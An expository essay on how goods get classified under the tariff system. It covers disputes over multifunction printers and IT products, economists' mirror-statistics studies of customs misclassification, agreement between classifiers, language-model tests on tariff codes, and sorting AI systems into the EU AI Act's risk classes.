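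The HS Committee also had difficulty classifying network equipment. It had put an Ethernet adapter, a device that connects a computer to a network, in the computer heading, and the EU had entered a reservation, a formal objection that reopens a decision. The World Customs Organization's *Classification of the "ENW-9500-F Fast Ethernet Adapter" in Subheading 8471.80* (2000) records that the committee then voted 16 to 15, at the EU's request, to study the boundary between "units" of a computer (heading 8471) and "accessories" (heading 8473) before classifying the adapter. Of the five countries that then sent in their views, Switzerland, Malaysia, Vietnam and Uzbekistan considered the adapter a unit. Cuba considered it an accessory because it adds a service to the main function of the host machine.

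### Printer or photocopier?

By the late 1990s an office could buy one machine that printed, scanned, faxed and copied. Computer printers, scanners and fax machines had headings in Chapters 84 and 85 of the HS, while photocopiers were in heading 9009, in the chapter for optical goods. The EU charged no duty on printers and fax machines but 6 percent on some photocopiers.

The classification depended on whether digital copying counted as "photocopying". If it did not, all the machine's functions fell within Chapters 84 and 85, and a legal note to those chapters required officers to classify it by its principal function. That would usually make it a printer. If digital copying did count, one function belonged to Chapter 90, so the note did not apply and officers had to use the general rules. An officer who found that no function gave the machine its essential character would then reach the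 last step of Rule 3 and choose the highest-numbered of the possible headings, 9009. The European Court of Justice had reasoned the same way in October 1997 about a Xerox copier that also sent faxes but could not connect to a computer. The 6 percent duty on such machines thus followed from the order in which the HS lists its chapters.

The American view appears in the World Customs Organization's *Classification of Multifunctional Digital Copiers* (2000). A photocopier uses reflected light to project an image of the original onto a photosensitive surface. A digital machine breaks the original into points of light, converts them into electrical signals and prints the resulting file. In the American view, the digital machine therefore contains a scanner and a printer but no photocopier, even though it makes copies. The Americans considered printing the principal function because the scanner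 and the fax also need the printer to produce paper output.

In May 2001 the committee agreed, by 22 votes to 14, that photocopying meant projecting an image and that heading 9009 did not cover digital copying. It then classified an HP machine and two Xerox machines as computer printers, by votes of 21 to 8, 22 to 12 and 20 to 14. The EU and Brazil entered reservations, and the World Customs Organization's *Decision That "Photocopying" Is Limited to the Projection of an Image* (2002) reprints their arguments. Both said the committee had relied on the Explanatory Notes, which are not binding and described only optical copying because no other kind existed when they were written. They argued that the wording of the heading contained no such limit.

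The EU also argued that these machines could not be computer units, because the legal note required a unit to be used "solely or principally" with a computer and these could copy without one. An officer who sees a machine on its own at the border cannot know how its buyer will use it. Brazil asked which heading covered digital copying if 9009 did not. This was a fair question, because the 2001 decision had removed digital copying from one heading without putting it in another. The committee had a Xerox model on its agenda that only copied digitally and could not connect to a computer, so it was neither a printer unit nor a fax.

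The committee reversed itself in November 2002 by 24 votes to 22, and a year later it tied at 33 to 33, according to Japan's (2009) brief in the later WTO case. Members then left the problem to the next general revision of the HS. The 2007 edition added a subheading for machines that connect to a computer and can do at least two of printing, copying and faxing. This settled how countries should classify the machines, more than eight years after Brazil had raised the issue, but left the duty open because the HS does not set rates. Some countries made the whole subheading duty-free, while the EU divided it and kept the 6 percent rate for many of the machines.

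### Twelve pages a minute

While the committee was deadlocked, EU officials needed a way to decide whether a machine that could both copy and fax was a photocopier or a fax machine. A 1999 Commission regulation had classified a machine that copied four pages a minute as a fax machine and one that copied up to 30 as a photocopier, but it set no threshold between those speeds. In January 2005 the Customs Code Committee, on which the member states sit, agreed that the ability to copy 12 or more A4 pages a minute in black and white indicated that a machine was a photocopier.

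The speed limit is an early example of a legal category that depends on measured performance, as some definitions of regulated AI now do. An officer could check a machine's speed with a stopwatch, and importers could find it in a sales brochure, whereas the machine's principal function was a matter of opinion. Speed also gave some indication of that function, since people who buy a machine mainly for faxing seldom need 30 copies a minute.

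Japan complained that the speed limit had no basis in the wording of any heading, and that faster output was an ordinary improvement, not a change in the nature of the product. As engines got faster, a fixed limit would gradually turn most of these machines into dutiable photocopiers. The exact limit was also arbitrary. When the EU adopted the 2007 edition of the HS, it set the duty-free limit at "not exceeding" 12 pages. A machine that copied exactly 12 pages a minute had been a photocopier under the 2005 statement and became duty-free in January 2007, although the technology had not changed.

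The 2007 rules also made the duty on slow machines depend on whether they could fax. A machine that could copy and fax was duty-free if it made no more than 12 copies a minute. One with the usual electrostatic print engine and no fax was subject to a 6 percent duty at any speed. A manufacturer of slow printer-copiers could therefore avoid the duty by adding a fax, which was probably easier than limiting the speed of a machine whose buyers wanted it to be fast.

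The European Commission itself later explained why speed was a poor test of a machine's main function. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 105/2012* (2012) classified a 153-kilogram machine that could make 51 copies a minute, more than four times the old limit. By then the EU had a separate subheading for machines whose principal function was digital copying, but the Commission decided that this machine did not belong there. It printed and copied at the same speed because one engine did both jobs, so speed could not show which was the main function. The paper trays and control panel could not show this either, since several functions shared them. The zoom related mainly to copying, but the Commission did not think that was enough, and it concluded that the machine had no principal function.

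### The Information Technology Agreement

Governments had meanwhile tried to prevent such arguments over technology products altogether. In the Information Technology Agreement (ITA) of December 1996, 29 WTO members promised to remove duties on a long list of these products. One part of the list consisted of HS headings. The other, Attachment B, described products in words, and these were to be duty-free wherever a customs authority classified them. The drafters added the descriptions partly because the HS was slow to catch up with new products. The ITA also covered the kind of network equipment in the 1998 case, so the question the Appellate Body had left open became much less important.

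The EU had insisted on keeping consumer electronics such as television sets off the ITA's list as far as possible, to protect Dutch and French television makers. This became a problem once computer monitors could also show television. In March 2005 the EU's Council adopted a regulation on flat panel displays "capable of reproducing video images from a source other than" a computer. The regulation treated these displays as televisions, which put them outside the ITA. In a statement on the vote, Ireland blamed "converging technologies" for the difficulty and asked for a solution that would not raise costs for manufacturers in Europe.

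The United States, Japan and Taiwan brought a WTO case in 2008 over three kinds of product. According to press reports cited in *Panel Report on EC–IT Products* (Conconi and Howse, 2012), American exports of these products to the EU were worth about $7 billion a year, and the EU collected around €300 million a year in duty.

| Product | Feature that led the EU to charge duty | Duty | Panel's answer |
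|---|---|---|---|
| Flat panel displays | Could show video from a source other than a computer | 14% | Multifunction monitors fall within the description "flat panel display devices" |
| Set-top boxes with a communication function | Had a hard disk or DVD drive, or went online without a telephone modem | 13.9% or 14% | "Modem" describes a function, and a recorder does not by itself exclude a box |
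| Multifunction printers | Copied more than 12 pages a minute, or could not fax | 6% | These are computer units, because the photocopier subheading covers only analogue copying |

The EU mainly argued that its promises were based on the technology of 1996. If a duty-free product later acquired the functions of a dutiable one, the EU said it could reclassify the product and charge the duty for the new function. It wanted the signatories to review the list and agree on additions before the ITA covered the newer machines. The American trade representative, Susan Schwab, replied that very few products would be eligible if the agreement covered only the technology of 1996.

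The panel, which reported in August 2010, ruled against the EU on all three products. It started from the words of the schedule and would not add limits that the EU had left out, since a government that wants to limit a concession can name a product's dimensions, technical features or tariff heading. "Flat panel display devices" was a general phrase, and the negotiators had known about monitors that took signals from several sources, so it did not matter that the digital visual interface (DVI), a newer type of connector, came after 1996. The words "which have a communication function" did not exclude boxes that also had other functions.

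The panel said that a product could lose its duty-free status if its maker added functions until the words "set top box which has a communication function" no longer described it. Customs officers would have to judge this case by case, from the machine's objective characteristics on arrival. The panel set no measure for when added functions would have this effect, so some uncertainty remained.

On multifunction printers, the panel read the old term "photocopying" narrowly. The HS materials on photocopiers mentioned lenses and mirrors, so the panel concluded that the subheading meant analogue copying. The EU objected that the drafters had simply described the machines of their day. The complainants made a similar argument about modems. The panel could reply that a description of internal parts is more specific than a description of what a box does. That distinction is reasonable, but the HS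 Committee had split 33 to 33 over whether photocopying included digital copying, so the text can hardly have been clear.

The panel also considered what makes a printer a computer unit. The legal note covered units "of a kind" used solely or principally with a computer. The panel held that this referred to a machine's design and intended use, as shown by its physical characteristics, and not to how a particular buyer used it. The Federal Circuit took a different approach to Ford's vans nine years later, giving weight to contracts and market research as well as to the vehicle.

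Some importers paid duty under a rule that had not been published. In April 2007 the EU's Customs Code Committee voted for an explanatory note that excluded set-top boxes with a hard disk or DVD drive from the duty-free category, but the EU did not publish the note until 7 May 2008. The WTO panel report *Tariff Treatment of Certain Information Technology Products* (2010) lists rulings before then in which French and Czech officers relied on it. France had classified a box with a hard disk as duty-free in August 2005, but in July 2007 it put such boxes in a 13.9 percent category. The panel held that the EU had broken its obligation to publish such measures before enforcing them. It rejected the same complaint about an earlier note, on boxes that connected to the internet by means other than a telephone modem, because no one had produced a ruling that relied on that note.

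### Reading old words broadly or rewriting the list

Conconi and Howse, an economist and a lawyer, approve of the result. They argue that a firm deciding whether to develop a new product needs to know what duty it will face, and that a "rigid list" makes the duty unpredictable because each new function may take the product outside the agreement. In their view, the panel in effect extended the list to new products that combine features of listed and unlisted ones. They also suspect that the EU reclassified products to protect European manufacturers, though they admit that the evidence is anecdotal, since the EU publishes little about how member states vote. If they are right, a customs authority can have as strong an interest in how a product is classified as an importer does.

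Conconi and Howse approve with reservations. In an earlier dispute, over chicken that was both frozen and salted, the Appellate Body had held that a complaining country need only show that goods could fall in the lower-duty category, without ruling out the higher one. They warn that if every product whose classification is in doubt gets the lower rate, firms may design products to create that doubt. A television maker, for example, would have a reason to add a computer connection whether or not its customers wanted one. A panel that reads a category broadly to protect honest innovators therefore also makes tariff engineering easier.

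The EU's case for renegotiating was stronger than its defeat suggests. It had given up duties on computer monitors and deliberately kept them on televisions. Making screens usable as either duty-free gave exporters part of what they had failed to obtain in 1996, without their offering anything in return. In the 1998 case, the Appellate Body had described tariff negotiations as "give and take" and told exporting countries to make sure that schedules protected their interests. Governments may also promise less in future if they expect judges to extend their commitments.

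The EU's position was weak because the EU would go on collecting the duty until the signatories agreed on a new list, so it had little reason to hurry. Signatories had already proposed a successor to the ITA, but in 2010 the panel gave their proposals little weight because the talks had not produced an agreement. More than 70 governments belonged to the ITA by then. The HS Committee's attempt to classify multifunction printers shows how long a revision can take even when it sets no duty rates.

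Litigation was also slow. The EU did not appeal, and the WTO's members adopted the report on 21 September 2010. The European Commission's *WT/DS377*, a summary of the case, gives 30 June 2011 as the deadline for compliance, more than six years after the regulation on flat panel displays. Five days before the deadline, the EU published rules that made many of the products duty-free. The complainants objected that some duties remained and that the rules were so vague that ports could apply them differently. One remaining duty was 2.2 percent on machines whose principal function was digital copying, and the Customs Code Committee proposed identifying them by copying speed. The Commission's regulation on the 51-page machine followed in February 2012.

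Disputes over tariff commitments on technology goods have continued. In April 2023 a WTO panel ruled that India had broken its commitments by charging tariffs of up to 20 percent on products such as mobile phones. EUbusiness reported that the tariffs affected up to €600 million of EU exports a year.

The wording of a category largely determines which of the two remedies is available when technology changes. The panel could extend "flat panel display devices" to new machines because the phrase described a product in general terms. It could not extend a subheading whose notes described lenses and mirrors to digital copiers, so they needed a new category. A legislature that has defined AI too narrowly can at least amend its own statute without the consent of 70 other governments, but firms can rely on the old wording until it does.

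## Trade statistics: how much misclassification there is and who does it

The importers in the court cases and trade disputes argued openly about products that everyone could examine, but an importer who declares a false code hopes to escape notice. Economists therefore have to estimate misclassification indirectly, by comparing two records of the same goods, known as mirror statistics. When a Hong Kong firm sells to mainland China, Hong Kong officials record an export and Chinese officials record an import. Only the Chinese record determines the duty, so the importer has a reason to falsify it, while the exporter has little reason to falsify the Hong Kong record.

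The two records rarely match even when everyone is honest. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, and goods that leave in December may arrive in January. But there is no obvious reason for these differences to grow with the duty rate, so researchers test whether the gap is wider for products with higher duties.

Fisman and Wei (2001), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, a working paper that became an influential journal article in 2004, compared the records for 2,043 products that China imported from Hong Kong in 1998. They defined the gap for each product as

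gap = log(exports recorded by Hong Kong) − log(imports recorded by China)

and estimated how it varied with China's import tax, meaning the tariff plus value-added tax:

gap = a + b × (tax on the product) + error

The estimate of b was 2.82, so a tax rate one percentage point higher went with a gap about 3 percent wider. Suppose Hong Kong records $100 of exports of each of two products, one taxed at 30 percent and the other at 40 percent, and China records $90 of the first. The estimate implies that China would record only about $68 of the second. China would collect about $27 on each, so the higher rate would raise almost no extra revenue. The estimate also implies that revenue peaks at a tax rate of about 35 percent, slightly below China's average rate of 36 percent.

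The size of the gap means little by itself. On average China recorded more imports than Hong Kong recorded exports, because Chinese officials counted some goods that had only passed through Hong Kong as Hong Kong goods. Fisman and Wei argue that this error should not depend on the tax, since the same rate applied either way. Their finding that the gap grows with the tax rate became slightly stronger when they dropped the products for which Hong Kong was mainly a transit port. The best sign that importers were responding to the tax is that the estimated gap did not grow with the tax rate for products whose importers were fully exempt from the tariff. Still, the tax explained less than 2 percent of the variation in the gap across products.

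### Finding false codes in the totals

A gap in value could come from a false price, a false quantity or a false code. To detect false codes, Fisman and Wei added a term for the tax on similar products, meaning the others in the same four-digit heading:

gap = a + b × (tax on the product) + c × (average tax on similar products) + error

An importer who wants to declare a false code needs a plausible one with a lower tax. If importers do this, more of a product should go missing when its neighbours carry low taxes, so c should be negative. The estimate was −3.57. If two products both carried a 40 percent tax, but one had neighbours taxed at 40 percent and the other had neighbours taxed at 20 percent, this estimate implies that the ratio of Hong Kong's figure to China's would be about twice as high for the second product.

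The results for physical quantities are more revealing. Fisman and Wei found no detectable effect of a product's own tax on the quantity missing until they took the neighbours' tax into account. Then b was 7.59 and c was −7.40, so the two effects almost cancel out when the taxes are equal. The quantity missing therefore depended on the difference between a product's tax and its neighbours' taxes. Importers seem to have declared roughly the right quantity of goods but put some under a neighbouring code. The evidence is weaker for changes over time. Between 1997 and 1998, changes in a product's own tax still mattered, but the estimated effect of changes in its neighbours' taxes was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

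If this is right, misclassification is most likely between similar products with different duty rates. When all the subheadings under a heading carry the same duty, importers have no tariff reason to choose the wrong one, however vague the wording.

### What importers do when one route closes

Some products are easier to misdeclare than others. *Differentiated Products and Evasion of Import Tariffs*, by Javorcik and Narciso, compares German exports with the import records of ten Eastern European countries between 1992 and 2003. The gap between the two grew with the tariff in eight of the countries. Each additional percentage point of tariff was associated with a gap 0.4 percent wider for homogeneous goods, such as copper, and 1.7 percent wider for differentiated goods, such as fitted kitchens, which have no exchange price or published benchmark for a customs officer to check.

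Javorcik and Narciso found that importers evaded duty by declaring false prices, but found no sign of misclassification within headings. This differs from the Chinese result, possibly because importers who can get a false price past customs do not need a false code.

Javorcik and Narciso's later paper, *WTO Accession and Tariff Evasion*, supports that explanation. It covers 15 countries that joined the WTO between 1996 and 2008. New members must normally accept the price on the exporter's invoice. This rule is meant to stop customs officers overvaluing goods, but it also makes it harder for corrupt officers to accept a false low price in return for a bribe. Before a country joined, a tariff ten percentage points higher was associated with a 6.5 percent wider gap in the unit price. After it joined, the relationship disappeared. Ecuador joined in 1996 but had five years to adopt the valuation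 rules, and the relationship lasted there until that period ended. The valuation rules therefore probably caused the change.

Total evasion did not fall, because importers seem to have turned to other methods. After accession, a tariff ten points higher was associated with a gap in quantities almost 11 percent wider. Javorcik and Narciso also used Fisman and Wei's test for false codes. An earlier version of their study, *Accession to the World Trade Organization and Tariff Evasion* (2013), reported that the effect of neighbouring tariffs more than doubled after accession, but the final version reports only "some indication" that it grew. The evidence that evasion moved from prices to quantities is strong, but the evidence that false codes account for part of the shift is weaker, since smuggling would also make quantities go missing.

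Something similar happened in the Philippines, according to a study by Yang that Javorcik and Narciso cite. When the government began to inspect shipments before they left the exporting country, importers split orders into shipments too small to need inspection and sent goods through duty-free processing zones.

Bressan and Mattos (2023), in *Nontariff Barriers and the Elasticity of Customs Duties Evasion*, studied a sudden tax increase in Brazil. In May 2004 the government extended two taxes, with a combined rate of 9.25 percent, to almost all imports. The taxes applied to the value of the goods plus existing duties, so the increase was larger for products with higher duties. The total tax rose by 9.25 points on a duty-free product and by about 12.2 points on a product with a 20 percent tariff and a 10 percent industrial products tax. These differences came from the formula, not from decisions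 about particular products, so evasion is unlikely to have caused them.

Bressan and Mattos found that one extra percentage point of tax widened the gap in value by about 2 percent (they give 1.98 in one place and 2.43 in another). Cutting the tax on a similar product by one point increased the missing value by 0.54 percent, about a seventh of the effect Fisman and Wei found in China. Both studies found evidence of misclassification, but their estimates of its scale differ widely.

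About a quarter of Brazilian imports needed a licence, for which the importer had to describe the goods in detail before shipping them. The gap for these goods was much less sensitive to tax, widening by less than 1 percent for each extra point. Bressan and Mattos conclude that importers treat licensing as an extra layer of enforcement. That is plausible, but some importers of licensed goods also had less to gain by cheating, because these goods carried much lower taxes and over a quarter of them entered under a scheme that suspends taxes on materials used to make goods for export.

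Fines did little to discourage evasion elsewhere. Brazilian officials audited about 19 percent of imports, and the audit rate varied little with the tax. The usual penalty was 75 percent of the tax evaded, so an importer who evaded a dollar of tax could expect to pay about 14 cents in fines.

### French exports and Malagasy imports, container by container

National totals can't show which shipments were misdeclared. In *Containing Tariff Evasion*, Anne, Chalendard and colleagues (2023) used each shipping container's unique number to match French export declarations with Malagasy import declarations for 7,461 containers sent between 2014 and 2016. They removed freight and insurance from the Malagasy values and calculated the duty each importer would have paid if it had declared the same goods and value as the French exporter.

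| Product codes in the two declarations | Share of containers | Average duty lost per container | Share of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 49.3% | €121 | 13.6% |
| Different, lowering the duty | 19.3% | €1,854 | 81.8% |
| Different, with no effect on the duty | 16.0% | €606 | 22.1% |
| Different, raising the duty | 15.4% | −€497 | −17.5% |

The losses in the table include undervaluation, so customs also lost revenue on containers with the right codes, or with wrong codes that carried the same duty rate.

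The codes differed for half the containers. Of these, 38 percent had codes that lowered the duty, 32 percent had codes that left it unchanged and 30 percent had codes that raised it. Most misclassification was therefore not strategic, in the sense of reducing the tariff bill. The paper's introduction describes most misclassification as neutral, but the duty was unchanged for only about a third of these containers.

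Some of the differences probably reflect how carefully each side filled in its form. On average, importers listed six more products per container than exporters. A French exporter pays no duty on the shipment and has little reason to list every product separately, so the French record is not always more accurate.

If honest mistakes raise and lower duties equally often, as Grainger's interviewees believed, then the 15 percent of containers with codes that raised the duty should be matched by another 15 percent with honest mistakes that lowered it. Strategy would then explain only about 4 percent of containers. But codes that lowered the duty cost the government more on average (€1,389 per container) than codes that raised it brought in (€813).

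Anne and colleagues also found that misclassification that lowered the duty was more common at high tariff rates, especially in containers of above-median value, which is another sign of strategy. Random mistakes would produce some of this pattern too, because they can't move a product at Madagascar's top rate of 20 percent to a higher one. The overall loss from misclassification is harder to explain by chance, since random swaps between codes should roughly cancel out.

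Madagascar would have collected 24 percent more duty if importers had declared what the French exporters did, so it lost about 19 percent of the duty it was owed. Undervaluation accounted for two thirds of the loss and misclassification for one third, but the misclassification figure is net. Codes that lowered the duty caused losses equal to 61 percent of the total, and codes that raised it offset 29 percent. A customs service that corrected only the underpayments would therefore recover nearly twice the net loss from misclassification. Importers who used lower-duty codes also tended to undervalue their goods. Undervaluation cost €465 on the average container in this group, against €121 where the codes matched.

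Five of the 602 importers accounted for three quarters of the loss, though they brought in less than 9 percent of the imports by value. The five largest importers accounted for less than 1 percent of the loss. These shares overstate the concentration somewhat, because the total loss is net of overpayments. Even so, the importer's identity alone explained more than half of the variation in value gaps, compared with about 2 percent for the tariff rate. The same importers tended to have large gaps from year to year. Importers without a tax number were more likely to undervalue goods with high tariffs, and state-owned firms were less likely to.

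Malagasy inspectors changed the declared value of only 3.7 percent of shipments, which reduced the losses by 1.8 percent. They were less likely to correct high-value shipments than low-value ones. Anne and colleagues say that this could reflect corruption or simply the difficulty of predicting evasion.

### Smuggling, collusion and false origin

Mirror statistics miss some kinds of evasion. Smuggled goods may appear in neither country's records, and an exporter who understates the price to help the importer leaves no gap between them. Some gaps are also unrelated to tariffs, because importers may misreport goods to reduce value-added tax or profit tax, or to avoid a licence or a ban.

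Two customs services can also classify the same product differently in good faith. During the deadlock over digital copying, for example, a shipment of multifunction printers could have had one code on departure and another on arrival. By contrast, tariff engineering need not leave a gap between export and import records. Heartland's syrup was the same product when it left Ontario and when it reached Michigan. A gap may therefore come from a false declaration, a clerical error or a disagreement over classification, and researchers need other evidence to tell these apart.

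False origin is a separate problem that matters for American tariffs. The extra duties on Cyber Power's cables applied because the cables came from China. An importer can escape such a duty by declaring a different country of origin, even if the code and price are correct. If China then records an export to the United States while American officials record an import from a third country, the gap between the Chinese and American figures grows although nobody misclassified the goods. Anne and colleagues could not study false origin because they included only goods that both countries recorded as French exports to Madagascar. Javorcik and Narciso cite a 2008 study that found more indirect trade through Hong Kong in products with higher Chinese tariffs, even though that route had no legal tax advantage.

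American tariff policy in 2025 also showed how much work it takes to check declarations. Until then, low-value parcels entered the United States free of duty. In February 2025 the government tried to end this exemption for Chinese goods, but reversed the decision when customs officers could not cope with the work. *Tariffs and State Capacity* (Madsen, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May the government let importers pay a fixed amount per package instead. With a fixed charge, neither a false code nor a false price changes the duty on a parcel, but a false origin still can. The episode is little evidence of how often American importers misclassify goods.

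### When finer categories pay

Madsen and colleagues, economists at New York University, modeled how finely a government should divide goods into categories when importers may lie. The government wants to raise a set amount of revenue at the least cost to consumers. It can charge a percentage of the declared value, which requires officers to check prices, or a fixed amount per unit, which needs no price check but falls more heavily on cheap goods.

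Suppose one category covers a cloth worth $1 a yard and another worth $4. A fixed duty of 50 cents a yard is 50 percent on the first and 12.5 percent on the second. If the government splits the category and charges 20 cents and 80 cents, the rate on each cloth is 20 percent. Officers still don't need to check invoices, but they do have to tell the two cloths apart. In the 1830s, British mills could make rolled iron bars that looked like hammered iron, which carried a different duty. One writer at the time thought the officer in charge of iron imports needed to know chemistry.

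In the model, the government should use finer categories when it becomes cheaper to train officers to distinguish between goods. If price checks become cheaper instead, it should merge categories and charge a percentage of the price. A detailed tariff is therefore useful mainly because it lets the government charge fixed amounts without distorting prices too much.

Madsen and colleagues tested the model on American tariffs from 1789 to 1842. The customs workforce grew from about 200 in 1816 to 2,000 by the 1840s, but only 24 of them were appraisers, who assess value. Over the whole period, the number of distinct tariff rates tripled to around 150, and the share of goods with fixed duties rose from about a tenth to a half. This suggests that the government had become better at telling goods apart but not much better at checking prices. In 1846 Congress replaced every fixed duty with a percentage.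 Importers' declared unit prices for the affected goods then fell by about 40 percent relative to goods that had not had a purely fixed duty. That estimate allows for a shift towards cheaper varieties, but it is based on only 18 goods.

The model assumes that trained officers always classify goods correctly. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that importers misclassify goods, and mention the $365 million Ford paid in 2024 to settle the dispute over its vans. They consider undervaluation the bigger problem, citing nineteenth-century officials and the finding that it caused most of Madagascar's losses. But the Malagasy figure for misclassification is what remains after subtracting overpayments. Evidence from countries that joined the WTO also suggests that importers turn to other methods when they can no longer declare false prices. A fixed duty likewise removes the benefit of declaring a false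 price.

Finer categories can also create more opportunities for misclassification. Fisman and Wei found that goods went missing from import records when similar products carried different taxes, and every new category with its own rate adds another such boundary. So splitting a category is worthwhile only if officers can check the distinguishing feature more cheaply than they can check the price, and if importers can't easily fake it. The imitation hammered iron met neither condition unless the port had an officer who knew how to test it. A law that divides AI models into several tiers has the same problem at every boundary.

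## Tests of agreement: do independent classifiers reach the same answer?

A category can fail even when nobody is trying to exploit it, because competent officers may apply the same rules to the same product and reach different answers. The European Union is a good place to look for this because it has one tariff, which each member state's customs offices apply separately.

In September 2004 the United States complained at the WTO that EU customs offices disagreed with one another. *Nothing Dramatic (… regarding administration of customs laws)* (Hoekman and Mavroidis, 2009) reviews the case, *EC – Selected Customs Matters*. One of the products was blackout drapery lining, a fabric that keeps light out of a room. German officers classified it using an interpretative aid that only they used, and did not rely on decisions from offices elsewhere. The panel found that their decisions differed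 from those in Belgium, Ireland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and ruled that the EU had broken its duty to administer customs law uniformly. In November 2006 the Appellate Body reversed that ruling because the panel had not shown that the German practice necessarily led to different results. Hoekman and Mavroidis also write that the classification was uniform across the member states, which is hard to reconcile with the panel's account. The case is better evidence that the offices worked separately than that they disagreed for long.

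The evidence is firmer for the other product, flat LCD monitors with a digital video interface. Dutch officers classified them as video monitors and charged 14 percent duty, while other member states let them in duty-free as computer monitors. The EU admitted the difference but said it had since corrected it, and the Appellate Body upheld the finding against the EU.

### How often customs experts are wrong

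American courts sometimes find that Customs chose the wrong code. Midwest of Cannon Falls, an importer of holiday decorations, contested the classification of 29 items, and the Court of International Trade held that Customs had misclassified 25 of them. In 1997 the Federal Circuit ruled for the company. The 86 percent is not an error rate for Customs, because Midwest chose which items to contest. Many of them also raised the same question about what counts as a "festive article", so one mistaken reading could produce most of the errors.

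Canada's Auditor General estimated more broadly that importers misclassified 20 percent of the goods entering the country in the 2015–16 fiscal year (cited in Grainger). The figure includes both honest mistakes and deliberate misclassification, and it is accurate only if the auditors chose the right codes. It is well below the rate for French containers arriving in Madagascar, half of which had different codes on arrival, but there the two sides filled in their forms without seeing each other's.

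The hard-to-classify goods that Grainger's informants described fall into two groups. In the first, the classifier lacks knowledge, such as the recipe of a processed food, or puts a product under "Other" without noticing that a more specific code exists. In the second, even a fully informed classifier could hesitate. For example, a food supplement that doctors give to kidney patients might be a food or a medicine. Training and better descriptions reduce errors in the first group, but only a ruling or new wording can settle cases in the second.

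### Asking language models for tariff codes

Researchers have recently used tariff classification to test language models. They needed products with known correct codes, and we can learn at least as much about the tariff from how they obtained these products as from the models' scores.

Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025, *ATLAS*) took their codes from the public database of U.S. Customs rulings. They collected 18,731 rulings and held back a random 200 for the final test. A small language model turned each ruling into a product description, and the model under test had to supply the ten-digit U.S. tariff code. Customs issues rulings only on products that somebody asks about, so the test products are probably harder to classify than ordinary imports. The model that wrote the descriptions had seen the correct codes, and could have included or left out details that determine the code.

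*HSCodeComp* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) used 632 products from a large online shopping platform, with the sellers' messy descriptions. Two experts coded each product, a senior expert settled their disagreements, and the team dropped any product for which neither code was valid. Another senior expert then recoded a random tenth of the products and disagreed with 2 percent of the codes, or about one of the 63 products. This figure understates how often experts disagree, because the team had already resolved or removed the hardest cases. The rate at which the first two experts agreed would be a better measure of how clear the tariff is.

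Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, a team that includes Chinese customs staff, ran their own system on the same 632 products in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026). They scored only the six digits of each code that are standard internationally.

| Test | Products | Source of the correct code | System | Right at six digits | Right at ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
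| Yuvraj and Devarakonda | 200 | Customs rulings | Llama model trained on rulings | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| Yuvraj and Devarakonda | 200 | Customs rulings | GPT-5 | 55.5% | 25.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | 632 | Human experts | GPT-5 with product images | 60.0% | 29.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | 632 | Human experts | GPT-5 with images and search tools | 62.4% | 46.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 632 | Human experts | Six-stage workflow with a Qwen model | 64.2% | Not scored |

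Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have come out since, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now. The drop in accuracy as the categories became finer is more useful. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the best system chose the right chapter for 82 percent of products, the right four-digit heading for 72 percent and the right ten-digit code for 47 percent. Yang and colleagues put experienced human experts at 95 percent on the full code. When they gave three systems the decision rules that the experts had written down, one got worse, one improved slightly and one did not change.

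Zhang and colleagues think models fail because they classify a product by one aspect and don't apply the rules that rank the others. For example, models often put plastic film for phone screens under "other articles of plastics", although another heading names self-adhesive plastic film.

The system disagreed with the experts' six-digit code on 226 products. For each one, a different language model first judged the case from the text of the tariff, and then a person with customs training confirmed or overruled its judgment.

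- In 96 cases the rules gave more support to the system's code than to the experts'.
- In 34 cases the experts were right and the system was wrong.
- In 83 cases professional classifiers could reasonably disagree.
- In 13 cases the description or the recorded code was faulty.

One of the 96 was a packet of loose freshwater pearls for making jewelry. The experts had coded them as finished articles of pearl, but the check classified them as loose pearls because they were unstrung. The Supreme Court made the same distinction in Bernard Citroen's case in 1912. The cases open to disagreement included a washing machine's control board and an HDMI video cable, which countries classify differently.

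If the check is right, the experts who wrote the answers chose the less well-supported code for 15 percent of the products, even though a colleague who recoded a sample agreed with them almost every time. Another 13 percent had more than one defensible code, although the HS rules are meant to give every product exactly one. The true share may be higher, since nobody checked the products on which the system and the experts agreed. But Zhang and colleagues call the results preliminary. They were judging their own system, and they relied on one human reviewer, who saw a model's verdict first. They also say that crediting the system with the 96 cases and the 13 faulty ones would raise its accuracy to about 85.8 percent, but their counts give about 81.5 percent.

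### Sorting AI systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has far fewer categories. It prohibits some systems, puts heavy duties on high-risk ones, requires others to be open about their use of AI, and leaves the rest largely alone. With so few classes, two people will often agree by luck. Statisticians correct for this with measures such as Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

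Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two lawyers each call a quarter of all systems high-risk. If they chose those systems at random, they would still agree 62.5 percent of the time. If they actually agree on 85 percent, kappa is 0.6. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, works for any number of raters and can count some disagreements as smaller than others.

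appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) was an early attempt to apply the EU's risk classes to concrete cases. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, classified 106 AI systems under the drafts that the EU institutions had produced by then. The systems came from a public library and covered ten business functions, such as purchasing and customer service. appliedAI judged 19 to be high-risk, 44 low-risk and one possibly prohibited, and could not decide on the other 42, or 40 percent. The high-risk share was therefore between 18 and 58 percent, compared with the European Commission's forecast of 5 to 15 percent.

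The uncertainty varied by business function. Nine of the ten systems for human resources were clearly high-risk, and 13 of the 14 for marketing and sales were clearly low-risk, but seven of the ten for accounting and finance were unclear. Much of the uncertainty came from phrases such as "safety component". For example, it was unclear whether an AI system counted as a safety component if a backup prevented harm whenever the AI failed. When appliedAI discussed the unclear cases with European institutions, it heard that most could fall into the low-risk class.

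The study predates the Act's final text, adopted in 2024. According to appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database*, which includes these systems, the 2023 analysis did not consider an exemption that takes some listed systems out of the high-risk class. The 40 percent measures how often one group could not decide, not how often two groups would disagree.

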